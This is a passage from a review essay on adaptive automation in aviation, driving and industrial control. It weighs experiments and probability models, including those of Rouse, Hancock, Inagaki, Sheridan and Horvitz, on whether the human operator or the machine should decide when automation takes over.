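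The computer can take over one of these jobs, usually tracking, while the experimenter measures how well the person does the rest. The experimenter can make the work harder by having more pumps fail or more gauges stray. Students can learn the whole set in about an hour, so these experiments are much cheaper than testing airline crews in a flight simulator.

The use of a tracking task limits what the results can show. Participants can hand over tracking by pressing one button, which in one of the experiments was on the joystick they were already holding, and this frees them from a job that needs constant attention. Rouse's argument is weakest for tasks like this, as it is for switching on an autopilot. Even if machine-initiated help did clearly worse on tracking, that would be weak evidence of how it would do with a fault that takes a minute's thought to describe.

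### Early results from the 1990s

Inagaki cites a 1991 experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird in favour of human initiative. Participants did everything by hand, had the computer do the tracking throughout, or decided for themselves when the computer should track. They managed the fuel more efficiently when they could decide. The experiment shows that optional help can work better than permanent help or none, which Rouse never denied. It does not compare human initiative with machine initiative, because the computer did not decide when to take over the tracking in any of the three conditions.

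Brian Hilburn and colleagues compared human-initiated and machine-initiated help in an experiment reported in Morrison's collection. Each participant did four 20-minute sessions. In two of them, participants turned on automatic tracking whenever they liked, which they did between three and ten times a session. In the other two, the computer turned it on after an on-screen warning. In both cases, the automation tracked without error for two minutes, and participants then resumed tracking themselves. Overall task performance suffered slightly under both arrangements, but less when participants made the choice. They presented this as a trend in a preliminary analysis.

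The computer replayed the choices that another participant had made, which kept the number and timing of the changes equal. But this meant its help came at times that had suited someone else. The result therefore measures what people lose when they have no choice and the timing isn't based on their needs. A machine that responds to the person's actual situation, as Rouse proposed, might have done better.

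The group's next experiment did use the person's own performance. The computer monitored the gauges, and participants had to catch the faults it missed. If they caught fewer than 57 per cent, the computer handed monitoring back to them. Some participants had to accept this, while others could refuse. The first results showed no clear advantage for either arrangement.

Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) studied how tiredness affects human initiative. Eight psychology students worked for 100 minutes, including two 20-minute periods in which they could hand the tracking to the computer and take it back. Their average use of the automation fell from 280 seconds in the first period to 168 seconds in the second, although their fuel errors more than doubled, from 522 to 1,178 gallons, and they reported in questionnaires that they were more tired. The students with the largest fuel errors used the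 automation most in the first period, but those with large errors used it little in the second.

Rouse would expect this, since the people who most needed help had stopped asking for it. However, the students differed so much from one another that the fall in use was not statistically significant. They may also have found tracking easier after an hour's practice and felt less need to hand it over. Most importantly, the computer never started the help itself. The experiment showed a possible weakness in relying on people to ask for help, but it did not test Harris and colleagues' conclusion that automatic triggers would be appropriate for tired pilots.

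Inagaki reports that a 1994 experiment by Harris, Goernert, Hancock and Arthur found that, when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly, people who had to switch the automation on themselves might benefit less than people whose computer did it for them. Of the early results, this one supports Rouse most strongly. It makes sense because people can arrange help beforehand when they see a busy period coming, but not when workload rises suddenly.

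### Suggesting help or imposing it

When people initiate help themselves, they must both notice that they need it and decide whether to have it. Some later experiments had the machine detect the need in every condition and varied only whether the person had a say in getting help.

In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a thesis supervised by David Kaber, Clamann (2003) had 40 novices do a simulated air traffic control task while watching a gauge. When their gauge monitoring showed that they were overloaded, the computer either suggested a change in the automation or imposed one. Each participant who had automation tried both arrangements. While the automation was on, participants did significantly better at air traffic control if the computer had suggested it than if the computer had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to do harm when the automation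 helped with analysis or decisions, because considering a suggestion adds a task to already demanding mental work, but the results gave no sign of this.

That counts against Rouse, though the comparison may make suggestions look better than they are. If people accept help when they are ready for it, the automated periods will start at better moments than those the computer imposes. This is a benefit of asking, but a fair test would also count the time when people left a suggestion unanswered.

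In *On the process of automation transition in multitask human-machine systems*, Hancock tested four ways of starting automatic tracking with 32 experienced pilots. The system started it by itself, started it unless the pilot refused, started it on the pilot's command, or left the initiative entirely to the pilot. When the system acted alone, tracking performance differed from that in the other three conditions, and the pilots were more tired. Hancock concludes that doing several tasks at once is more demanding when the system controls the option to automate.

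This bears on whether people still have authority at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where they have only a veto. The main contrast in Hancock's experiment was between the machine acting alone and every arrangement that gave the pilot some say, including a veto. Being able to refuse an action may have mattered more for these pilots than having to approve it. But they were awake and watching the screen, and a veto is much less useful to someone who is not.

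*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes a US Army study from November 2025 that had the most experienced participants of these experiments. Twenty-four Army aviators, with about 2,600 flight hours each on average, did four ten-minute blocks of a version of the task battery that also included radio calls. Software estimated their workload from the jobs on the screen and those due in the next five seconds. When the estimate rose too high, the machine either lit a switch to suggest automating a job or took the job over. When the estimate fell too low, it either suggested returning a job to the aviator or returned it.

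The researchers periodically froze the simulation and asked the pilots about the current situation. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for understanding it averaged about 0.84 when pilots decided and 0.64 when the machine did. Pilots who decided for themselves also trusted the automation more and spent less time checking tasks they had handed over. Their workload ratings hardly changed, at about 61 out of 100 when they decided and 62 when the machine did. Having to consider each suggestion did not make them feel noticeably busier, contrary to what Rouse's argument would imply.

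The difference in understanding is large, but the questions may have favoured the pilots who decided. One question was about which jobs had been automated in the previous round, and people easily remember a switch they pressed themselves. On questions about current readings, pilots who decided scored lower on average (0.56) than those whose machine decided (0.64).

The machine-initiated version was also unusually strict, because pilots could not refuse, reverse or request a change. Hardly anyone in the dispute wants such a system outside emergencies. Vogl and colleagues make a good case against machine initiative without an override, but they do not show that asking first is better than acting and letting the pilot undo it.

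### The person's choice against the machine's trigger

In other experiments, one condition had the person notice when help was needed and decide whether to use it, and the other had the machine do both. This comparison is closer to the choice Rouse wrote about, but its outcome depends on how good the machine's trigger is.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, report the clearest advantage for machine-initiated help. In one experiment, participants' brain signals determined when the tracking task switched between automatic and manual. In another, participants switched it themselves. Those who had this control managed the fuel less well and reported higher workload. Bailey and colleagues also compared the two systems and found that people using the brain-triggered system had a lower workload and were more aware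 of the gauge settings.

The two systems were tested in separate experiments, so differences between the groups of participants could explain part of the gap, but the result is still hard to dismiss. Participants could hand over tracking easily, yet managing the automation seems to have been a burden, perhaps because deciding when to press a button takes more attention than pressing it.

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) found a similar burden when people supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles. Participants either set the level of automation themselves or worked with software that changed it according to their performance. Setting it themselves raised their workload, as Rouse would predict, but they also noticed more changes on the display and were more confident in their decisions. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether a designer cares more about reducing workload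 or about avoiding missed changes.

Sauer and colleagues (2012) added loud noise as a source of stress. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated industrial process, then tested them for four hours, with and without noise. One group controlled the automation themselves. For the others, the machine changed it after certain events or when their performance fell. No arrangement clearly produced better performance. *Teaming with Technology* reports that people who had control managed the system more actively and were more self-confident. The review also links help triggered by poor performance to higher perceived workload, fatigue and anxiety in some cases, and suggests that operators may worry about losing control whenever their performance drops.

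The noise made this test harder than one in a quiet laboratory, but noise alone does not overload people to the point where they have no time to press a button.

In *The Effects of Automation Invocation Procedure and Dynamic Display Relocation on Performance*, another experiment with professional pilots, Hancock (2007) found that the better initiator depended on which task was automated. When the computer took over fuel management, pilots tracked better and more steadily if the system had started the automation. When it took over tracking, they managed the fuel more steadily if they had started the automation themselves.

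Hancock concludes that the operator should normally initiate automation, except when incapacitated, but these results alone look more evenly split. Rouse's argument may explain the split. Fuel management takes planning, so a pilot has to think about when to hand it over, while anyone struggling with the joystick knows at once that tracking has become difficult. If so, machine initiative helps more with tasks that are hard to hand over at the right time.

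The table lists the experiments that compared initiators or levels of consent. A dash means that no clear effect in that direction was reported.

| Experiment | Who started the change | Better when the machine decided | Worse when the machine decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilburn and colleagues (1993) | Participant, or computer replaying someone else's choices | – | Overall performance, slightly |
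| Harris and colleagues (1994) | Participant or computer | Benefit from automation when workload changed abruptly | – |
| Clamann | Computer, by suggestion or by order | – | Air traffic control during automated periods |
| Bailey and colleagues | Participant, or computer using brain signals | Fuel management, awareness of gauges, workload | – |
| Hancock, two arrangements | Pilot or system | Tracking, with fuel management automated | Steadiness of fuel management, with tracking automated |
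| Hancock, four arrangements | Pilot, system, or system with the pilot's consent or veto | – | Fatigue, demands of multitasking |
| Sauer and colleagues (2012) | Participant, or computer after events or poor performance | – | Active management, self-confidence |
| Kidwell and colleagues (2012) | Participant, or computer using performance | Workload | Noticing changes, confidence |
| Vogl and colleagues (2025) | Computer, by suggestion or by order | Average score on current readings | Understanding, trust |

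Human-initiated help produces better results more often than machine-initiated help, but mainly on confidence, trust, fatigue and understanding. Results on task performance are mixed. Counting the results for each side can also mislead, because it gives Hilburn's replayed timings the same weight as a trigger that responds to the participant.

### Few direct comparisons in the reviews

Reviewers have combined the results of many studies, but most of those studies do not compare human-initiated with machine-initiated help. *Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis, covers 35 studies and reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35, safety measures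 by 0.30, trust by 0.40 and workload by 0.50.

These benefits are useful, but they are relative to fixed automation or manual work. Johnson counted a system as adaptive whether the machine or the user started the changes, so none of the four averages, including the 0.50 for workload, indicates which should start them. Johnson also compared kinds of trigger and found the largest gains with triggers based on the person's state and the smallest with those based on performance. This comparison can inform the design of a machine-initiated system, but it does not show whether such a system is preferable to one in which the user starts the changes.

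Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 studies, mostly from cars and aviation. Only six covered human-initiated automation, so at most six could have compared it with machine-initiated automation. Overall in the review, machine initiative tended to give better performance, while human initiative tended to give better awareness and more trust.

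The studies that Saghafian and colleagues review reached different results on workload. Park and colleagues found lower workload with machine initiative, using both ratings and objective measures, while Sauer and colleagues, using ratings alone, found lower workload with human initiative. People may feel less burdened when they are in charge, even if they are doing more. The Army aviators' results fit this explanation. The software's estimate of their workload was higher when they decided (25.3 against 22.7), but their own ratings were not. Saghafian and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that neither approach could maximise performance while preserving awareness.

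In November 2024, a year before its report on the aviators, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory published a review intended to produce design guidelines. In it, Vogl and colleagues repeat Rouse's argument that human-initiated automation adds a task, which can be intrusive for pilots who are already overtaxed. They make this claim in the review's definitions, without an experiment to support it. The laboratory's later experiment did not find that pilots who had to decide felt busier, so the claim needs more support than they offer.

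Calhoun's review, which favoured human initiative, did address the right question, but few studies were available. Readers who treat these four reviews as independent evidence will overestimate how much is known.

### Why the results conflict

Workload is the most obvious reason for the conflict. Rouse predicts that machine initiative helps only when people have almost no attention to spare, and participants who can still manage three tasks and press a button have some left. Machine initiative did better in the 1994 experiment, where workload could jump without warning. Hilburn and colleagues suggested that the machine might decide better when workload is high and the person when it is low. Averaging results across easy and hard periods would hide any such difference.

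A change that a machine announces beforehand interrupts less than one without notice, and experimenters have been inconsistent about giving notice. In Hancock's experiment with four arrangements, visual warnings were slightly more taxing than spoken or combined ones. Harris and colleagues instead gave students notice of their coming workload, showing them a graph of the next two minutes in one of the two periods. The students made smaller fuel errors with the graph, 771 gallons against 928, but the difference was not significant. If the effect is real, a forecast could solve part of Rouse's problem without giving the machine any authority, because people could ask for help before they became too busy.

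People gain more from being able to refuse automation when it is less reliable. Hilburn's automatic tracking never failed, so participants had little reason to refuse it. In the Army study, the researchers set the automation to score about 80 per cent on most jobs so that automating everything would not always be best. A pilot who scores 90 per cent on a job loses ten points there by handing it over, and should do so only if the freed attention gains more elsewhere. Pilots can judge this partly because they have some idea of how well they are doing, which a standard estimate of workload does not tell the machine.

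Many of the participants were novices. Students who first saw the task an hour earlier have to think about when to use the automation, while a pilot who has used an autopilot for years may turn it on out of habit. Experiments with students may therefore underestimate how well human initiative works for professionals. Novices may also accept a machine's interruptions more readily because they have no routine to disrupt. Experience cannot fully explain the results, however, because Clamann's novices did better with suggestions and Hancock's professionals sometimes did better when the system took the initiative.

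A better test would vary the effort of asking for help. Some participants could request help by pressing one button and others by selecting a fault from a menu, each at low and high workload. Experimenters could compare both methods with a machine that decides when to help, and does so equally accurately in every condition. If Rouse is right, machine-initiated help should have its largest advantage over the menu at high workload. Little or no advantage there would be strong evidence against the argument. None of the experiments in the table had this design.

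### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

Participants in these experiments lose points if they neglect a fuel tank, whereas a pilot who does so may die. Fear can narrow or sharpen attention, so we cannot infer from calm students' button presses how often a frightened pilot would remember the button.

Experiments also struggle to reproduce surprise, because participants learn in training that the automation will switch, and some see it switch several times in 20 minutes. A pilot might meet an unrequested takeover once in a career. Experiments may therefore understate how much a sudden change confuses people, and correcting for this would strengthen the case for human-centred automation. They may also overstate how readily people ask for help, since participants have just practised doing so.

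The experiments involve little testing relative to how rarely emergencies happen. The 24 Army aviators spent a total of 16 hours on the task, which is enough to measure average trust or understanding but not to observe an event that happens once in many thousands of hours.

Averages can even point the wrong way. Suppose people who start the help themselves score 80 out of 100 in ordinary minutes and 20 when overloaded, while people with machine-initiated help score 78 and 70. If overload takes up 2 per cent of the time, the averages are

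- human-initiated: 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 20 = 78.8
- machine-initiated: 0.98 × 78 + 0.02 × 70 = 77.8.

Human-initiated help scores one point higher overall in the experiment, but it fails badly in the minutes that Rouse was worried about. A designer of safety equipment would want separate scores for those minutes, and would need many more such minutes than most experiments contain.

The participants were also conscious, facing the screen and expecting something to go wrong. The experiments therefore did not test operators who are incapacitated or unaware of a problem, for whom the case for machine initiative is strongest. Hancock's exception for incapacitated operators is sensible, but it rests on reasoning rather than his data. Researchers could study unawareness by hiding a fault from participants and measuring how long they take to ask for help.

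## When acting beats warning or asking: the probability arguments

Emergencies are too rare for most experiments to show whether the human or the machine should decide during one. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, has tried to answer this question with probability theory instead. In 2003 Inagaki wrote that the question of authority "cannot be solved by qualitative discussions alone".

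In his chapter in *From Muscles to Music*, edited by Borys and Wittenberg (2003), Inagaki gives a short mathematical argument against any fixed principle. A designer who may choose only arrangements in which the person always has the last word can do no better than one who may choose any arrangement, including those in which the machine sometimes has it, because the second designer has all of the first one's options. Inagaki asks why anyone should solve the problem under the stricter condition.

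The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the designer can tell which arrangement is best. Billings's principle is a safeguard against designers who cannot foresee everything. Similarly, some people never lend money to friends because they are bad at telling good loans from bad ones, even though they miss a few good loans as a result. To overcome the principle, Inagaki has to identify particular situations in which the machine should take over and show how much that would help.

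*Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995) attempts a probability argument of this kind for large industrial systems. Its model includes operators who distrust the computer's warnings or misunderstand the situation, and it implies that responsibility should shift between person and computer as circumstances change. The later models, which deal with cars and aircraft, are easier to follow.

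### Braking for a driver who has not reacted

Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. The machine can warn the driver or apply the brakes. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, call these support by warning and support by action. In their model, the machine first judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous. If it is, it checks whether the driver is braking and helps only if not.

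The model needs four probabilities. Inagaki and Sheridan leave them as symbols, so the numbers here are only illustrative:

- The machine recognises a dangerous situation as dangerous: 0.95.
- It correctly detects that an inactive driver is not braking: 0.99.
- It mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one: 0.01.
- A driver who gets a warning brakes in time: 0.7. Call this *r*.

Let *d* be the chance that the machine correctly detects both the danger and the driver's inaction. If errors in the two checks are independent, *d* is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. A warning prevents the accident only if the machine gets both checks right and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first of these. The chances of preventing the accident are therefore

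- with a warning: *d* × *r* = 0.94 × 0.7 = 0.66
- with automatic braking: *d* = 0.94.

Since *r* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning in this model. That result depends on the assumption that braking, once started, always prevents the accident. On ice, or at high speed with little room, it might only make the crash less severe.

The machine can also be wrong when the road is safe and the driver rightly does nothing. The probability of such unwanted help is *f* = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, whether the machine warns or brakes. A false warning annoys the driver and may lead them to ignore the next one. False braking is worse, because the car behind may run into theirs.

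In the third case, the driver is already braking and the machine fails to detect it. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, since a modern car can easily detect whether its driver is braking. If it did happen, the car would only brake a little harder than the driver expected.

### How many false brakings is one accident worth?

Inagaki and Sheridan discuss these costs only in words, but it is easy to add them to the model. Let *p* be the share of moments that are dangerous with the driver inactive, and treat all other moments as safe. Let *C* be the cost of an accident, and *K* the extra cost of a false braking over a false warning. Automatic braking is the better choice if

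*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*.

The left side is the cost of the accidents that braking would prevent but a warning would not. The right side is the extra cost of braking unnecessarily.

Suppose there is danger and the driver is not acting in one moment out of 10,000, or 100 times in a million moments. Braking prevents 94 of the accidents and warnings prevent 66, a difference of about 28. But the machine also brakes unnecessarily about 9,900 times. Braking is therefore better than warning only if an accident does more than about 350 times the extra harm of braking, rather than warning, on a false alarm. With a tenth as many false alarms, the ratio falls to about 35.

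*K* is an average over all false brakings, from harmless jolts on an empty road to those that cause crashes. If one in 100 led to a crash as bad as those the system prevents, *C* would be at most 100 times *K*. That is less than the 350 times needed to justify automatic braking, so the system would do more harm than good. With a tenth of the false alarms, it could still be worthwhile. The case for letting the machine act therefore depends heavily on its false alarm rate, which the comparison of 66 and 94 per cent leaves out.

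The illustrative rate would be unacceptable in practice. If the machine made one judgement a minute, it would brake unnecessarily about once every 100 minutes of driving. It would be no better as a warning system, because fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Drivers would soon ignore the alarms, and *r* would fall.

A machine can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this harms warnings more than braking, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. Suppose waiting cuts false alarms to a tenth but lowers *r* from 0.7 to 0.4. Late warnings would prevent only 38 per cent of the accidents, while late braking would still prevent 94 per cent if the car had room to stop. A good braking system therefore acts later than a good warning system.

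Designers can also combine warning and acting. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes a simulation of a driver who has come to trust adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but can brake only gently. When the car ahead braked hard, the system either only warned the driver, warned and then braked if the driver did not respond, or warned and braked at the same moment. There were significantly more accidents with the warning alone than with either of the other two. Inagaki reports no such difference between the two systems that braked, which is a reason to give the driver a chance to respond first where time allows.

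### Blocking a lane change

Inagaki and Sheridan apply the same method to a case where the machine has to stop a driver from moving into the path of a faster car. The machine first infers the driver's intention, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the next lane is clear. If it isn't, the machine can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection).

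Suppose the machine detects the intention 85 per cent of the time and the approaching car 95 per cent of the time, so it gets both right in 81 per cent of cases. If 70 per cent of drivers give up the manoeuvre after a warning and 85 per cent do so when soft protection stiffens the wheel, warnings prevent 57 per cent of the accidents, soft protection 69 per cent and hard protection 81 per cent. These figures are again illustrative, but hard protection prevents the most accidents whatever the numbers, because it does not depend on the driver's agreement.

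The machine has a harder job here than in the braking case because it has to predict early what the driver is going to do. Drivers also disagree about how large a gap is safe, so no single threshold suits them all. Protection has one advantage over a warning. A driver who never meant to change lanes will find a false warning a nuisance, but won't notice a stiff steering wheel because they aren't turning it.

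When hard protection wrongly blocks a safe lane change, Inagaki and Sheridan count the loss as a missed chance to change lanes. This seems to understate the loss, because the driver may be swerving to avoid a child. The machine could even correctly detect a car approaching in the next lane and still force the driver into the worse collision. An error in automatic braking usually does much less harm than the accident the machine is trying to prevent, but an error in hard protection can do just as much harm as the accident.

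Drivers in simulator experiments were also less willing to accept blocking than braking. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the driver take back control, as soft protection does. Their suggestion is close to the exception Billings made for predefined situations.

### An engine failure on the runway

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a similar general rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) note that this rule covers only accuracy, while Inagaki's model of aborted takeoffs also includes how much time is left.

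If an engine fails during the takeoff run before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still have enough runway, and it varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and pull back the throttles.

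In a paper in the collection edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, Inagaki cites statistics on aborted takeoffs. Pilots abort about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one in 1,000 of those ends with the aircraft running off the runway. In 58 per cent of these overruns, the pilot had aborted above V1. Crews could have avoided 80 per cent of the accidents by continuing or by using the correct stopping technique.

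In the model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or be unable to decide. An error can lead to a needless stop, a takeoff that should not have happened, or an overrun. Inagaki compares the expected loss if a computer decides with the expected loss for two kinds of pilot. When in doubt, one kind assumes that the engine has failed and the other assumes that it is working.

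The answer depends on how close the aircraft is to V1. Suppose a pilot needs 1.5 seconds to begin stopping and a computer needs 0.2 seconds.

| Alert comes | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds before V1 | Both, even if the pilot hesitates | Pilot |
| 1.6 seconds before | Both, if the pilot does not hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| 1 second before | Only the computer | Depends on the situation |
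| 0.1 seconds before | Neither | Computer |

Well below V1, the pilot's slowness does little harm because plenty of runway remains. The pilot can use the time to recognise a false alert, which probably explains the pilot's advantage over a computer that simply obeys the alert. When an engine fails just before V1, the pilot is prone to stop because the rule seems to call for it, even though it is too late by the time the pilot acts.

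In that last situation, the computer is allowed only to continue the takeoff. Inagaki thinks no pilot would accept a computer that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to fly. The computer therefore only has authority to prevent a late stop, which is much narrower than "the computer decides" suggests.

The model also supports a rule that airlines could teach pilots without adding any automation. In every row of the table, an undecided pilot does at least as well by assuming that the engine works and continuing.

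### A better display as the alternative

A defender of human authority could respond to the takeoff model by proposing a better cockpit display. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is little time to do so. Inagaki concludes from the model that conventional warnings of this kind do little to reduce such accidents. If the display instead says "Go" when it is too late to stop, the pilot in the model does as well as the computer in the last row of the table. When only the computer can still stop in time, the better display does not settle whether the pilot or the computer should act.

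Inagaki, Yasuhiko Takae and Neville Moray tested the idea in 1999 in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. They varied the display, the moment of the failure and who had authority. In some runs the pilot had full authority, while in others the computer could take over and continue the takeoff if it determined that the pilot could no longer begin to stop before V1. Inagaki reports that the "Go" and "Abort" messages helped people decide correctly, but that some overruns still happened when the pilot had full authority and none happened when the computer could take over.

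The absence of overruns is expected, because a computer that works properly and prevents every late stop will prevent overruns by design. People sometimes overran the runway even when a display showed them what to do. This result is more informative because it suggests that part of the problem is how fast people can act, which better information cannot fix.

Such messages also go out of date quickly. An "Abort" message may be right when it appears but dangerous a second later. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, argue that this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence. They propose a display that shows how long the advice will remain valid.

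The takeoff model covers only engine failures, but other things can go wrong on a runway. In his chapter for Borys and Wittenberg, Inagaki himself observes that an engine fire the crew cannot put out may end worse than an overrun. A pilot who stops after V1 because of such a fire may be right, and a computer that forces the takeoff to continue would prevent it. But the chapter also notes that experts worked out the V1 rule in advance by comparing stopping and going in every situation they could think of. A pilot who follows the rule is already acting on their calculation, so letting a computer enforce it takes away less discretion than it might seem.

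### Burst pipes and a reactor valve

Inagaki, Moray and Makoto Itoh tested the same trade-off on a slower task. Thirty students ran a simulated heating plant in which pipes sometimes leaked or broke. A leak required a repair crew, and a break required shutting the plant down. The computer's warnings about which had happened were right 100, 90 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The computer could only advise in one mode, but in the other it could also send the crew or shut down the plant without an order.

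Far more accidents, such as a reservoir boiling dry, happened when the computer could only advise. However, Inagaki concludes in a paper in Scerbo and Mouloua that people should remain in control to avoid unnecessary shutdowns. People also lost less fluid than the computer when the fault was small, especially if the warnings were reliable, while the computer did better with severe faults. This matches the braking formula, in which action prevents more accidents but makes false alarms more harmful.

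The experiment also led Inagaki and colleagues to propose a level 6.5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it, without giving the operator a chance to veto it. This level is meant for emergencies in which waiting for a veto would take too long but acting without an announcement would confuse the operator.

In 2001, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated a nuclear emergency to compare levels 5, 6 and 7. A tube has burst in the steam generator of a pressurised water reactor, and a person or the automation must shut off the coolant in one pipe. This means sending a command to a valve, moving the valve and checking that it has closed. The researchers modelled these tasks as a network and ran it many times, with people and automation of varying reliability.

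According to Inagaki, level 6 finished the sequence soonest on average, while level 7 gave the operator the least workload. Level 5 was slower because the machine has to wait for permission. Level 6 may have been faster than level 7 because an operator who knows what the machine is about to do can step in sooner when it fails.

A designer must therefore choose between speed and workload even for a single valve. These two measures also leave out the operator's situation awareness. Furukawa, Inagaki and Niwa (2000), in *Operator's situation awareness under different levels of automation*, studied it with a similar kind of simulation, and thought that quantitative methods for it were not yet mature enough to guide design. A designer who optimises only what is easy to calculate may choose a level of automation that leaves the operator badly informed.

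### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Inagaki and Sheridan compare acting with warning. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research used similar mathematics to decide when a machine should ask. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design at the University of Wisconsin, still presents Horvitz's method as the foundational framework for software that offers help without being asked.

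The method gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The values in this table are illustrative:

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If *q* is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of asking is 0.8*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), and the expected values of acting and doing nothing are calculated in the same way. To maximise expected value, the program should do nothing when *q* is below one third, ask when *q* is between one third and seven ninths (about 78 per cent), and act when *q* is higher.

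These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to provide wanted help does more harm, which lowers it.

The same framework can represent Rouse's overloaded pilot, for whom even a question is a burden. Suppose the value of asking falls to 0.4 when the pilot wants help and 0.5 when the pilot does not, and the other values stay the same. Asking is then never the best option. The machine should act if *q* is above about 56 per cent and otherwise leave the pilot alone. Rouse's argument gives a good reason not to ask a busy person, but it does not show that the machine should act instead. When the pilot's needs are unclear, doing nothing may be better.

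Horvitz also recommends that a program do less, but do it correctly, when its inference is uncertain. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A car could likewise brake gently while the danger is uncertain and harder once it is clear. A false alarm would then do less harm, so the car could start braking on weaker evidence.

LookOut's mistakes wasted only a few seconds, because the user could close the calendar. Horvitz's method works in principle for more serious decisions, but the designer then needs much better estimates of the probabilities and of how much harm each mistake would do.

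### Where the assumptions matter

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the machine's two checks are independent. For braking, the assumption makes little difference. If one check is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 99 per cent, both are right between 94 and 95 per cent of the time, however their errors are related.

Whether errors are independent can matter a great deal for lane changes. Suppose the machine wrongly infers an intention to change lanes 10 per cent of the time, and wrongly classifies a clear lane as unsafe 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, they occur together only 0.5 per cent of the time, which Inagaki and Sheridan treat as negligible. But low sun might dazzle both the driver-facing and road-facing cameras. In the worst case, the errors would occur together 5 per cent of the time, ten times as often.

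The models also need probabilities that are hard to measure. If a car made three million judgements without one false braking, its maker could be 95 per cent confident only that the false-braking rate was below about one in a million, and only for roads and weather like those in the test. Training data can also skew the estimates. LookOut's classifier first learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one message in ten in a real inbox is about a meeting, a program trained on equal halves will overestimate the probability that a message is about one unless someone corrects for the difference.

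Estimates of human reliability can be wrong too. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) criticise earlier research on sharing decisions between people and software agents for assuming that human decisions are infallible. Inagaki's models avoid this mistake, but they need a figure for how often people fail in a real emergency. Experiments with participants who expect something to happen will probably underestimate that figure.

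People may also change their behaviour once they have the system. Of every 100 dangerous moments in the braking example, about 34 end in an accident with warnings and six with automatic braking. Drivers who relied on the brakes would have to get into almost six times as many dangerous moments before the advantage disappeared. That seems unlikely, so the result is fairly robust, though less so if warnings work well. If 95 per cent of drivers responded to warnings in time, the advantage would disappear with less than twice as many dangerous moments.

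Warnings can make people dependent as well. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students used simulated cruise control that could not brake hard enough for some emergencies. They completed three trials without alerts, then seven in which an alert signalled when to brake. In the next trial the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students reacted significantly late. The value of *r* that a designer measures for genuine warnings therefore does not show how drivers will cope when a warning is missing.

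Finally, someone has to decide how bad each outcome would be, and that can depend on details that a simple model leaves out. A pilot who doubts a ground proximity warning should usually climb, since a needless climb wastes time and ignoring a correct warning may kill everyone on board. The choice is harder when the pilot doubts an instruction from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, because a needless climb could bring the plane close to a third aircraft. Inagaki and Parasuraman found in 2000 that the best policy in that case depends on the system's reliability, the chance of meeting other traffic and the harm that errors and delay would cause.

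Billings's complaint about limits set by designers also applies here, because whoever sets *C* and *K* in the braking formula largely determines when the car will overrule its driver. Designers who refuse to put numbers on accidents still make this choice, since, as Horvitz points out, a threshold chosen directly also implies a set of values. With the error rates in the braking example, a car maker that offers only warnings is acting as if the harm of an accident were less than 350 times the extra harm of a false braking. LookOut let its users set the values or the thresholds themselves, but car makers would find it harder to give drivers that freedom, because the people in the car behind share the risk.

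## What switching by the machine does to awareness, skill and trust

The braking formula includes crashes and false alarms but not the effects on a person of working with such a machine for months, which are the human-centred school's main practical worry. A machine that takes over tasks and hands them back might leave people confused about who is doing what, too passive to notice a fault, and unsure how far to trust it. But some of this harm comes from automation of any kind, and only the harm from unrequested switching is an argument against machine initiative.

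### Out of the loop

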